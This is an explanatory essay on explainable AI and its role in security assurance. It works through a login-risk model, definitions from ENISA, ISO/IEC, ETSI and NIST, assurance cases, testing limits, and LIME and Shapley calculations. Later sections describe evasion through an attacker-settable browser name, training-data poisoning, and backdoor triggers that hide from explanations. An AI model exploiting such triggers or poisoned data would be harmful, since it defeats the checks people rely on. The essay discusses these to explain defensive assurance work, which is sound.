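# Explainability of AI Decisions for Developers, Auditors and End Users, and Its Role in Security Assurance

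## What is an explainable AI decision, and who needs the explanation?

An AI decision is explainable if a person can understand how the system reached it and explain it to the end user. The research field is usually called "explainable AI", or XAI. Explainability matters wherever software scores or refuses people, such as in loan applications, medical diagnoses and bail hearings, and in computer security, where systems continually assess which logins, files or payments look dangerous.

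In *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (December 2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorted about forty algorithms by type and called an algorithm explainable if a human "such as a developer or an auditor" can understand its decision and then explain it to an end user. ENISA mentioned explaining the decision to an end user only as an example of what understanding allows. Treating it as a requirement makes the definition stricter, and the person affected by a decision has good reason to prefer the stricter version.

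Suppose someone enters the correct password for an online service, but the service blocks the login. A model gives the attempt a risk score between 0 and 1, based on whether the account has used this device before, which country the connection comes from, and how many wrong passwords came just before. This attempt scores 0.80, and the service blocks anything above 0.50. The person logging in may be a thief with a stolen password or the account's owner with a new phone.

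The model produced the 0.80 score, but someone at the company chose the 0.50 threshold, presumably by weighing annoyed customers against stolen accounts. An explanation of the block should therefore cover that choice as well as the score.

### Why people can read a decision tree but not a neural network

A trained model is a procedure for turning inputs into an output, and training sets the numbers inside it, called parameters. For the login model, a training program goes through many past logins that people have already labelled honest or fraudulent, and adjusts the parameters until the model's scores fit those labels reasonably well. The company then keeps the parameters fixed and uses the model, and nobody has to write down a reason for its scores at any stage.

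In some models, the reasons for a decision are visible. A decision tree, for example, is a chain of questions. The first might be whether the device is new to the account. If so, the next is whether more than three wrong passwords came first, and if so, whether the connection comes from a country the owner has never logged in from. Each path ends in a score, so an engineer can find out why an attempt scored 0.80 by following its path and reading the questions. ENISA calls this local explainability, which means explaining why a particular input led to a particular output. The whole tree also shows which features matter most across all logins, which is global explainability. ENISA requires both before it calls an algorithm fully explainable. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and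 Technology (NIST), calls such models self-interpretable because the model itself serves as the explanation.

Given the same facts, a neural network instead multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, puts the sum through a simple curve and feeds the results into another layer that does the same, and so on. The network may have millions of weights or many more. Each weight affects the score of nearly every login, so no single weight stands for "new device" or "wrong country". Even an engineer with full access could not find a readable reason for a decision by printing out all the numbers.

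ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), the international technical specification on explainability, distinguishes having access to a model from understanding it. A model is a "closed box" if outsiders can obtain only its outputs. It is an "opaque box" if people cannot follow its decision criteria by examining its structure, which is usually the case for a model with millions of parameters. People call both kinds a "black box", which hides the difference. For example, a decision tree on a vendor's server is closed, but people could read it if the vendor shared it. A neural network remains opaque even when anyone can download it.

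ENISA's ratings roughly follow this distinction. Decision trees and linear regression count as fully explainable. Random forests, which pool the votes of many trees, count as only globally explainable because one can see which features matter overall, but no single path accounts for a given decision. Image-recognition networks and the language models BERT and GPT-3 count as not explainable. The table is dated, since current language models will write out reasons for their answers on request, although this does not make the models themselves readable. The labels are also coarse, because a decision tree with nine thousand branches is no easier to follow than a network. ENISA also gave support vector machines its top rating, although by its own description they separate the data in a higher-dimensional space, which most people cannot picture. A more useful test may be what ISO/IEC calls simulatability,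 which is whether a person can take the information, apply the criteria in their head and get the output.

Phillips and colleagues report disagreement about whether readable models have to be less accurate. They note that some researchers describe a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and they cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that there has to be one. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should avoid an opaque model unless they can prove that no readable model is as accurate.

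When nobody can read a model, developers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program computes after the decision, often just by querying the model with chosen inputs. Unlike a decision tree, which shows the mechanism itself, a post-hoc explanation describes the mechanism, and the description can be wrong.

### Understanding a decision and relaying it

Suppose the login model is a tree, and a security analyst at the company has followed the path and knows exactly why the attempt scored 0.80. The customer gets only a message about "unusual activity". The first step has worked but the second has failed, perhaps because nobody translated the analyst's terms or because the company would rather not tell a possible thief what gave him away. Detail alone does not help, because an accurate explanation is useless to someone who lacks the background to follow it. Phillips and colleagues give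 the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding one way to a colleague, another way to an undergraduate and yet another way to friends with no training.

The opposite failure is worse, I think it is fair to say, for anyone who cares about security.

A support agent reads a customer a scripted explanation for a blocked sign-in: "You signed in from an unusual location." The explanation is plausible, but nobody has checked it against what the model did. Suppose the score came mostly from a run of wrong passwords and hardly at all from the country. The customer changes a network setting, tries again and is blocked again, still unaware that someone is guessing their passwords. Because the explanation sounds plausible, the customer is less likely to ask again than if it had been vague.

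The agent with the script is easy to overlook, because discussions of explainability tend to go straight from the engineer to the public. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, includes among its audiences staff who take decisions with an AI system's support and who "need to relay meaningful information" to the individual concerned. These staff need more information than the individual does. To give the reasons for a decision, an organisation has to know which features, interactions and parameters mattered most, put them into everyday language, and show how a statistical result applies to this person's circumstances. The last step is hard because a score of 0.80 describes logins that resemble this one, while the agent has to explain the decision to a single customer who has just bought a phone.

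The ICO also wants organisations to ask whether their explanation tools are good enough to give "meaningful and accurate information" about a complex system's logic. This check rightly comes before staff pass an explanation on, because an agent on the telephone cannot test the explanation and would repeat any errors in it.

Staff may have to relay more than the reasons for a decision. The ICO distinguishes six types of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, what data went into it, how the organisation has guarded against unfairness, how it has ensured safety and performance, and what impact the system may have. Most have two versions. An outcome-based explanation covers the particular case (why the service blocked this login), while a process-based one covers how the organisation designed and ran the system (how it tested the model and who approved the threshold).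 A locked-out customer mostly wants the outcome-based explanation and the name of a team that can review the decision.

### What the standards bodies ask for

Several other definitions are similar to ENISA's. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, prefers the word "explicability". Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) defines that term and transparency, and includes a definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI.

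| Source and term | What has to be possible | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA: explainable | A human understands the decision and can explain it onward | A developer or auditor, then an end user |
| ISO/IEC 22989, as ETSI quotes it: explainability | The system expresses the important factors behind its results | Humans in general |
| ETSI: explicability | Someone can account for an action or understand it | A lay person |
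| ETSI: transparency | An action is open to inspection and has no hidden properties | Third parties who examine the system |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254: explainability | The audience comprehends the reasons for the system's behaviour | A given human audience |

The older ISO/IEC definition includes the phrase "important factors". No useful explanation lists every factor, so someone has to choose which ones are important, and much of the later trouble starts with that choice. TS 6254 adds the audience to the definition. Under its definition, the same login model can be explainable to an engineer but not to a customer, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is explainable without specifying to whom.

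ETSI glosses explicability as "show your working", the demand a teacher makes of a pupil in mathematics. Transparency is the further demand that no part of the working stay hidden. The two can come apart: a company that publishes every weight of a neural network has been transparent and has explained nothing. Nor do the standards bodies agree on what transparency is. For ISO/IEC it means that appropriate information reaches the relevant people, with a warning that inappropriate disclosure can violate security or privacy. A company that keeps its threshold from customers could meet that definition, but it would struggle with ETSI's, although ETSI adds that it does not mean to override the protection of intellectual property. (ETSI is not quite consistent about its own vocabulary either. It treats explicability and explainability as interchangeable in the specification above, whereas in ETSI's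 *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) explicability is the general term and explainability the one for AI. Little hangs on this.)

None of these definitions includes an explicit test of whether the explanation is true. The word "understand" does seem to require this, since a person who believes a false explanation of a decision has not understood it. But that person feels just as well informed as someone with the true explanation, so a definition that relies on the word alone provides no way to tell them apart.

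Phillips and colleagues deal with this by splitting the requirement into four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The quality of those reasons does not matter yet.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipient understands them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
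- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* states that a system can satisfy the first two principles with an explanation that misdescribes how it works, as the support agent's script does. It also distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. The service may be right to block a thief but give the wrong reason, or it may wrongly block the owner and correctly report that the new phone was the cause. In the second case, the correct explanation lets somebody find the mistake.

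None of the other definitions includes knowledge limits, which Phillips and colleagues illustrate with a program that identifies birds. The program should report that it finds no bird in a picture of an apple, and that a blurred picture of a bird is too poor to identify the species. A login model could likewise receive a login from a kind of device that was absent from its training data. A score of 0.80 would then mean very little, and the model should instead report that it has no basis for a score, so that the service can use another check.

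### Must an explanation be accurate, or only understandable?

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, an explanation can express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose an analyst sees that the blocked login came through a network that criminals often rent, and concludes that the block was correct. She has a good justification. But if the model has no input about networks, she has learned nothing about why it returned 0.80, and the next thief, on a network with a better reputation, may get through.

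The specification also allows explanations for end users to focus on the aspects they can control, even if this puts comprehension above faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Several paths often lead from input to output, and an explanation can select among them. This seems reasonable because a customer cannot change the country they are in, but they can confirm a new phone. Mentioning the phone helps them more than a full account of the score, which would make that fact harder to find.

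The opposing argument is that an inaccurate explanation can do more harm than none when someone acts on it. Phillips and colleagues describe a human examiner who compares two photographs of faces while an algorithm points out which parts of the face are useful. If the algorithm points to the wrong parts, the examiner can reach a wrong decision.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. "We blocked this login because the device was new" is incomplete if wrong passwords also raised the risk score, though it may be complete enough for a customer. If the new device had no effect on the score, the sentence is false, and being clear doesn't make up for that. If the device added a little to the score and the wrong passwords added a lot, mentioning only the device is true but misleading, and the wrong passwords may be what the customer most needed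 to know about for security.

Checking an explanation is not simple either. ISO/IEC define "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes. This test is sensible but weak. If new devices and wrong passwords nearly always appear together in the company's records, the explanation "it blocks new devices" will predict the blocks very well, even if the model responds only to the passwords.

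### What developers, end users and auditors want to know

TS 6254 lists many stakeholders, including users, developers, providers, integrators, evaluators, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects". Its typical AI user works with the system's output, such as a judge with a risk score or a doctor with an automated diagnosis, but its example of an end user is a person applying for a loan. In the login case, the support agent works with the output, and "end user" means the customer, who is affected by it.

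Developers need explanations that help them find out what is wrong with the model. Because developers can change the system, ISO/IEC consider an explanation more useful to them when it refers to the system's own characteristics, even in terms a customer would not understand. Phillips and colleagues mention debugging and evaluating training data as uses for explanations. ETSI points out that explanation methods have uncovered spurious patterns, which are accidental regularities in the data that a model has learned and that lead it to wrong decisions. A single blocked login interests a developer mainly as a symptom of a problem in the model. A useful explanation might be, "The model treats every new device as suspicious, including phones that customers have just bought, because the training data contained few legitimate logins from new phones."

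End users want to know why the system made this decision about them and what they can do about it. According to the ICO, a person who thinks the reasoning is flawed can use the explanation to challenge the decision with a coherent argument, and a person who finds it sound can change what they do next time. Both uses need a reason specific enough to act on, and a challenge also needs somebody to receive it. A customer whose login was blocked, for example, would want to hear: "We blocked this login because it came from a device you have not used before; if it was you, confirm it from your old phone or ask our staff to review the block."

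The auditor needs to check whether the evidence supports the company's claims. The company may claim that its model blocks risky logins and treats customers evenly, but an auditor who did not build the model cannot take the developer's word for that or judge it from one case. The auditor therefore needs good records more than a well-worded explanation. ETSI requires system documentation to identify which events the system logs, and recommends that each record include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. It accepts that a detailed record of every decision could overload the system. A record with these details lets the auditor run the login through the same version of the model again and compare the message to the customer with the factors that produced the score. The auditor would want to hear, "Version 12 of the model scored this login at 0.80 against a threshold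 of 0.50, the logged inputs reproduce that score, and the reason we gave the customer is among the factors that raised it."

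## Why does security assurance call for explanations?

Security assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its security claims, even when someone is trying to break it. A company with a secure login model lacks assurance if nobody there can explain why they believe the model is secure. Assurance requires someone to state what the system should withstand and give grounds for thinking that it does.

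An assurance case sets out those grounds in writing as a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The argument is easy to leave out. A folder of test reports, for example, contains evidence but no argument, so a reader cannot tell which claim each report supports or how much of the case would no longer hold if one report were wrong.

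### A small assurance case for the login model

One example of a security claim is "The score does not depend on anything an attacker can set freely." If it is true, a thief with a stolen password cannot improve his score by presenting himself differently.

The score can depend only on what the model receives, so the claim holds if, for each input, either an attacker cannot choose the value or the value does not affect the score. The login model's three inputs are the device, the number of wrong passwords and the country. Suppose the service recognises a device by a secret code that it stored there after an earlier login, and its own server counts the wrong passwords. An attacker then cannot choose either of those values, but can choose the country, because anyone can rent a connection in the owner's country for a few dollars.

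| Step in the argument | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives these three inputs and no others | The list of data sources | Documentation |
| An attacker cannot make a new device look known | Testers try to forge the secret code and fail | Test result |
| An attacker cannot edit the count of wrong passwords | The design description of the server | Documentation |
| The country makes no difference to the score | The questions along the paths of the decision tree | Explanation |

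The last step fails because the tree's score depends partly on whether the connection comes from a country the owner has never logged in from. A thief can choose the country, so the claim is false. It is better for the company to learn this from its own engineer than from an attack. The company can train a model without the country, or it can make a narrower claim: "An attacker who changes only the country cannot bring a login from a new device below 0.50." To support that claim, an engineer can take recorded logins from new devices, change the country in each, and check the scores.

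Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Documentation goes out of date, and a test covers only what the testers tried. An explanation read off a decision tree depends on how well the reader interprets the tree. For a neural network, the company would need a post-hoc explanation, which may be inaccurate.

ETSI also treats the overall trust value of an AI system as the sum of separate parts. Its specification on explicability lists identity, attribution, attestation and non-repudiation among the elements of security assurance, and it has people assess the learning process, the data sources and the system's actions separately. ETSI leaves open how to measure these parts. Adding them up seems doubtful for security, because an attacker looks for the weakest part, and excellent data sources do not make up for a device check that is easy to fool.

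### Why passing 300 tests is not enough

Suppose the company tests the model on 300 fraudulent logins chosen at random from its records, and the model blocks every one. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

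A failure rate of 1% may already be too high, because someone who has bought 100,000 stolen passwords would get into about 1,000 accounts. The bigger problem is that the rate applies to random attempts by thieves who resemble those in the records, whereas a real attacker tries variations until one works and then repeats it.

Suppose the company replaces the tree with a neural network and adds a fourth input, the browser name, which a visitor's software can set to any text. For years, the company's own monitoring program has logged in every few minutes under a rare browser name. Staff labelled all those logins honest, so the network has learned to give a low score to any login with that name. The name appears in only one in 100,000 of the fraudulent logins on record, so the chance that 300 random tests include it is about 0.3%. A network with no other fault would almost certainly pass all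 300, even though a thief who discovered the name could use it to get in every time.

ETSI uses the terms "input attack" and "evasion" for changing an input so that the model makes a mistake. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system, which keeps working as designed.

Published accuracy figures also do not separate accidental errors from attacks. ETSI wants designers to state how accurate they expect a system to be, and gives the example of a door that opens by face recognition. If such a door admits 100 people, two of whom should have been kept out, its precision (the share of admissions that were correct) is 98%. That figure is the same whether the camera confused two visitors with staff or two intruders used a trick that will work again.

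Besides sampling inputs at random, testers can look for inputs that make the system fail, as an attacker would. ETSI describes this as adversarial testing. If the model is small, testers can try every input. The original login model has 4,400 possible inputs (two answers about the device, eleven counts of wrong passwords and 200 countries), and a computer can score them all in moments. Adding a browser name of 20 characters, each one of 64 symbols, would multiply that number by about 10^36. ETSI acknowledges that checking every input is often intractable for this reason, and mentions a form of mathematical verification that puts bounds on the output instead. Such a proof would cover a whole range of inputs, including those nobody thought to try.

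When no such proof is available, testers have to decide where to look. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* recommends risk-based testing, in which testers direct their effort according to risk. They still have to work out where the risks are, and an explanation can help. Suppose an engineer requests an explanation of one ordinary blocked login and learns that the browser name contributed a little to the score. None of the 300 tests used the rare name, but she now knows that the score depends on something an attacker can set freely. She tries thousands of browser names and finds the one that belongs to the monitoring program.

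The explanation does not rule out other such dependences. It covers one login, or at best a collection of them, and the network might respond to the rare browser name only when that name is present. Explanations of ordinary logins would then show the browser name contributing nothing. Someone who plants a backdoor creates this situation deliberately, by training the model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. An explanation that reveals a forbidden dependence refutes the claim if a test confirms it, but the claim may still be false even if a hundred explanations reveal none.

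### York's four reasons for explaining

University of York's *Explainability*, a short piece of guidance on assurance, sets the objective that developers can explain a system's decisions when somebody requires it. It gives four reasons:

- **Justify:** an assurance or regulatory process may need a justification for a particular decision, for example why the service admitted a login that turned out to be a thief's.
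- **Correct:** developers who want to fix an error during training may need to know why the model made it.
- **Improve:** an account of the model's decisions may help them see which change would raise its performance most.
- **Discover:** they may need to know which parameters or characteristics strongly affect what the model learns.

All four reasons would apply even to a system that nobody wanted to attack. They are still useful for security, but not equally. "Discover" comes closest to the login claim, since it would lead an engineer to ask why the browser name affected the score. "Justify" is the riskiest, because under the ISO/IEC definitions a justification need not give the cause of a decision. A company could give a good justification for each of its 300 blocks ("this was a thief") without knowing that a browser name would have reversed any of them.

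### Is explainability a security matter at all?

In its December 2020 problem statement, ETSI wrote that explainability is "more related to assurance and trust than to security". It kept the sentence word for word in the report's January 2025 replacement. Neither edition gives an argument for the claim.

Both reports analyse security in terms of confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running). An explanation alone provides none of these. An engineer who has explained the model still needs a new model or another access check to stop the thief with the rare browser name. ETSI's reasons for wanting explanations also have little to do with attackers. It accepts that people may trust a simple recommender system without understanding it, but asks for transparency where lives depend on a decision, as in healthcare and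 self-driving cars. It adds that regulated industries such as finance have to show how they comply with the rules.

The sentence is correct if it only means that an explanation is not a defence. It becomes misleading if someone concludes that security teams can do without explanations, because security assurance calls for them. The 2025 report does not separate explainability from security so sharply. It discusses explainability in a chapter on design challenges, which it introduces as matters that people can regard as security challenges or that malicious actors can exploit.

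Three uses of explanations have direct security value. The first is finding a learned shortcut, such as the network's reliance on the monitoring program's browser name. ETSI notes that explanation methods have already exposed similar accidental patterns in other models. As soon as the company retrains the network without the browser name, attackers can no longer exploit that shortcut.

Security assurance also calls for explanations to help trace poisoned data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds false or wrongly labelled examples to the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. For example, a thief could open hundreds of accounts and log into them harmlessly for a year under one browser name, so that the company labels the logins as honest. ETSI warns that such data can be very hard to detect, because training sets are large and often come from many places. Looking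 for extreme values helps only with clumsy attacks. ETSI points out that people can sway opinion online by changing the emphasis without altering much data, and that a filter for unusual values may also remove real changes in behaviour. Cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, show whether anyone altered the data between sender and recipient, but not whether it was already bad when it was sent.

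In its security standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, ETSI (2025) expects that developers will discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". An explanation may then help connect a strange decision with the browser name, but connecting the browser name with the thief's accounts requires records of where each training example came from.

To reconstruct a break-in, investigators need to know why the model gave the login a low score, which version of the model scored it, what inputs the model received and which other accounts showed the same pattern. An explanation covers only the reason for the score, and the rest comes from the logs.

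Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "explanation" means. If an explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, only the search for shortcuts depends on explanations throughout, while the other two uses depend mostly on good records. ETSI's term "explicability" also covers the records, and a broader definition links the term more closely to security.

### What ETSI means by static and run-time explicability

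ETSI divides explicability into two stages. The first, static explicability, is documentation that should give someone who is neither a programmer nor a systems analyst a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps. ETSI's example is a garden camera that tells cats, dogs, foxes and badgers apart. A layperson can see what it is for and where its training pictures came from, and can test it by walking a dog past it or by checking that it does not recognise a deer.

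The documentation has three mandatory parts, which for the login model might look like this:

1. **The purpose of the system and the role of AI in it.** "This system estimates how likely a login is to be fraudulent. A trained model produces the estimate, and the service blocks any login above 0.50." ETSI wants this statement to allow only one interpretation and to make sense without any other document.
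2. **The data sources.** For each one, the company writes down where the data comes from, how it verifies that the source is authentic, and what the data is for. Past logins with their labels train the model, for instance, and the login server supplies the live inputs.
3. **The liable party.** Somebody has to be answerable for correcting errors in each part, such as the fraud department for the labels and the engineering team for the model.

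The company has to keep all this current. If the camera's makers add a component that recognises animals by their gait, the documentation has to cover that too.

None of this explains an individual score, but it might have prevented the trouble with the browser name. ETSI expects a company to be able to explain, for example, why it chose a given data source, and anyone who tried to do so for the monitoring program's logins would probably have removed them. Oddly, ETSI only "strongly recommends" the entry most likely to catch both the monitoring logins and the patient thief, which covers how the company checks that its data fairly represents what the system will encounter.

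Run-time explicability builds on static explicability and concerns a system in operation. ETSI defines it as a service that collects, keeps, provides and validates "irrefutable evidence" about an action's purpose and the data that contributed to it. People can then judge whether the action was valid when the system took it. They can also ask what happened to the data between its collection and its use, and what determines how the model's weights change when it learns.

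This comes close to what security engineers call non-repudiation, which is evidence, such as a digital signature on a payment order, that stops someone from later denying their part in a transaction. ETSI writes of preventing AI components from "denying" that they took part in an action, which is odd wording because only the people around a login model might have a motive to deny its part. A company facing a lawsuit could say that an employee blocked the customer, or an intruder could alter the logs to hide which model was running. ETSI considers its service related to non-repudiation but separate from it, because the purpose is to explain actions and not to settle disputes, although the evidence would look much the same in both cases.

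Full records of every decision could overload a system, so ETSI asks only for a clear rationale and a log of selected events. The record of each event must show what triggered it.

Which events a company logs matters a great deal for security. To save space, it might log only blocked logins, since those are the ones customers complain about. It would then have no record of a successful thief's login, which scored 0.20 and looked like thousands of others but is the event investigators most need.

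For a model as simple as this one, the company can store less and leave explanations to be computed when an investigator needs them. Suppose the service handles 1,000 logins a second, or about 86 million a day. Full records with explanations, at 10 kilobytes each, would take up about 860 gigabytes a day. Storing only the inputs, the score and the version number, perhaps 200 bytes per login, would take about 17 gigabytes. An investigator can still reproduce and explain any decision later, as long as the company keeps every version of the model and the model always gives the same score for the same inputs. This works less well for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, or whose inputs include long documents and live web pages.

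### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI's specification on explicability covers only part of what a secure AI system needs. EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including generative AI, from design to disposal. iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a catalogue page that reproduces the standard's opening pages, gives 8 December 2025 as the adoption date and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

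In a standard of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The difference shows how much weight ETSI gives to records and how much to explanations:

| What developers or operators do | Shall or should |
|---|---|
| Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts, to support security audits and incident response | Shall |
| Document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Shall |
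| Record the web address and the time of collection for training data | Should |
| Log the actions of the system and its users, to support incident investigations | Shall |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour | Should |
| Test every system as part of a security assessment before release | Shall |
| Use independent security testers | Should |
| Build in the means for human oversight | Should |
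| Make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for | Should |

Explanations appear only in the last row, as an example of how developers might make outputs easy to assess, "by ensuring that models outputs are explainable or interpretable". A company could meet every "shall" requirement in the table and still be unable to say why its model gave any particular score. This fits ETSI's view that explainability has more to do with trust than with security.

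Some of the recommendations look too weak for their purpose. ETSI asks for the web address and collection time so that developers who hear of a poisoning attack can check whether their training set contains the bad data. A developer who records only that the data came "from the public web" has arguably documented its origin, but cannot make that check. Likewise, logs that nobody analyses will help after a break-in but do little to reveal one.

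ETSI is stricter where a company relies on people to catch the model's mistakes. If human oversight is one of the controls that reduce a risk, developers or operators "shall" design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective. Suppose the company running the login service claims that a security analyst reviews every score between 0.40 and 0.60. An analyst who sees only the number 0.47 has no basis for overruling the model, so she will presumably let the login through every time. To show that her review reduces the risk, the company would have to give her something to judge the score by, most obviously an account of what produced it. ETSI does not say that explanations are compulsory here, but it is hard to see how showing her the score alone could meet the requirement.

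## How is an explanation of a single decision computed?

One version of the login model receives the device, country and hour of each login attempt. An attempt comes from a new device (A), from a country where the account's owner never logs in (B), and at an unusual hour (C). The model scores it 0.80, and the service blocks it because the score is above the 0.50 threshold. To find out why the model gave this score, an engineer can replace some of these facts with the account's usual values and run the model again.

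| Facts left as they were | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the owner's usual login) | 0.10 |
| New device | 0.40 |
| Unusual country | 0.20 |
| New device and unusual country | 0.80 |

Changing the hour does not affect any of these scores. Alone, the new device adds 0.30 and the country adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. The extra 0.30 comes from the combination and cannot be attributed to either fact alone. Explanation methods differ largely in how they treat this extra 0.30.

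### Reading the answer off the model

In a readable model, the explanation is the part of the model that applied to this login. The simplest kind of part is a rule. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) defines a rule as a set of conditions joined by "and", each comparing one feature with a value, and defines its size as the number of conditions. The rule "Block if the device is new and the country is unusual" has size two. This rule makes the same decision as the login model in every row of the table, but it does not reproduce the scores.

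A rule list is a series of rules checked in order, and the first one that fits the case determines the decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete list that the CORELS training program learned from data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The explanation for a 40-year-old with five earlier offences is the third rule plus the fact that the first two did not apply. A long list gets harder to read towards the bottom because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones do not.

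A linear score is a sum of points. In a five-line scoring system that Rudin shows, two or more earlier arrests add one point, an age of 18 to 24 adds one point, and an age of 40 or more subtracts one. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests and no points from the other lines scores two, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years of release. A 45-year-old with the same record scores zero, which corresponds to a 26.9% risk. An explainable boosting machine replaces the fixed points with a learned curve for each feature and adds the values from those curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the resulting explanation of each prediction as exact, because it consists of the same values the model adds.

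Reading such a model costs almost nothing, but finding a good one can be expensive. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of one more rule. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe even for a fairly small dataset, so CORELS relies on theorems that rule out most lists unseen. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, trained sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly aim for a small structure took significantly longer to train.

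### LIME: fitting a simple model around one decision

Suppose instead that the login model is a neural network. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to its weights, only the ability to send it inputs and read the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Describe the input by facts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
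2. Make many variants of the input by removing facts at random.
3. Query the model for its score on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted scores, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, step 5 fits the linear model *g* that minimises Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where *f* is the original model, *z* runs over the variants and π(z) is the weight of variant *z*.

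With three facts there are only eight variants, so the program can try them all. If a variant's weight halves with each fact removed, the fit gives the new device 0.50, the country 0.30 and the hour 0. The values for the device and the country each combine that fact's own effect with two thirds of their joint effect of 0.30. The fitted model scores this login at about 0.77 instead of the actual 0.80, because a linear model cannot represent the jump that the combination causes.

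These numbers depend on how fast the weight falls. If all eight variants count equally, the coefficients are 0.45 and 0.25. If only the closest variants carry much weight, they approach 0.60 and 0.40. No fact about the login determines which weighting is right. In larger problems, the program can try only a sample of the variants, and each run draws a different sample, so the coefficients can also vary by chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

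Most of the computing time goes to querying the model. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 variants, and about ten minutes for one by Inception, an image-recognition network. LIME can quickly show that a prediction rests on an absurd reason. The researchers used it on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier's 94% accuracy on unseen examples did not reveal that it relied on irrelevant words, but the explanation of one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

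LIME can fail when the chosen facts cannot express the reason for a decision. For example, a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which removing patches will not reveal. A straight line may also describe the model poorly, even close to the input, so LEMNA, a method designed for security, fits a weighted mixture of several linear models.

### Shapley values: sharing out the score

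Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among the players who earned it together. In this case, the players are the features and the payment is the rise in the score. The program starts from the owner's usual login, changes the features one at a time to their values in the login being explained, and records how much the score rises at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the rises for each feature.

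The three facts can be added in six orders. In three of them, the new device comes before the country and adds 0.30, raising the score from 0.10 to 0.40 whether or not the odd hour is already included. In the other three, it comes after the country and adds 0.60, raising the score from 0.20 to 0.80. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The country adds 0.10 when it comes before the device and 0.40 when it comes after, so its value is 0.25. The hour's value is 0. This splits the joint 0.30 evenly between the device and the country. The three values sum to 0.70, exactly the difference between 0.10 and 0.80.

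The general formula for feature *i* among *M* features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those features keep their actual values. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For the new device, the four possible sets contribute 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.45, as before.

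*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this to machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and set three conditions. The sum must match the model's output (local accuracy), a missing feature must get zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of the other features, its number must not fall (consistency). They proved that only Shapley values meet all three. LIME can violate local accuracy with its usual settings, as in the 0.77 example above.

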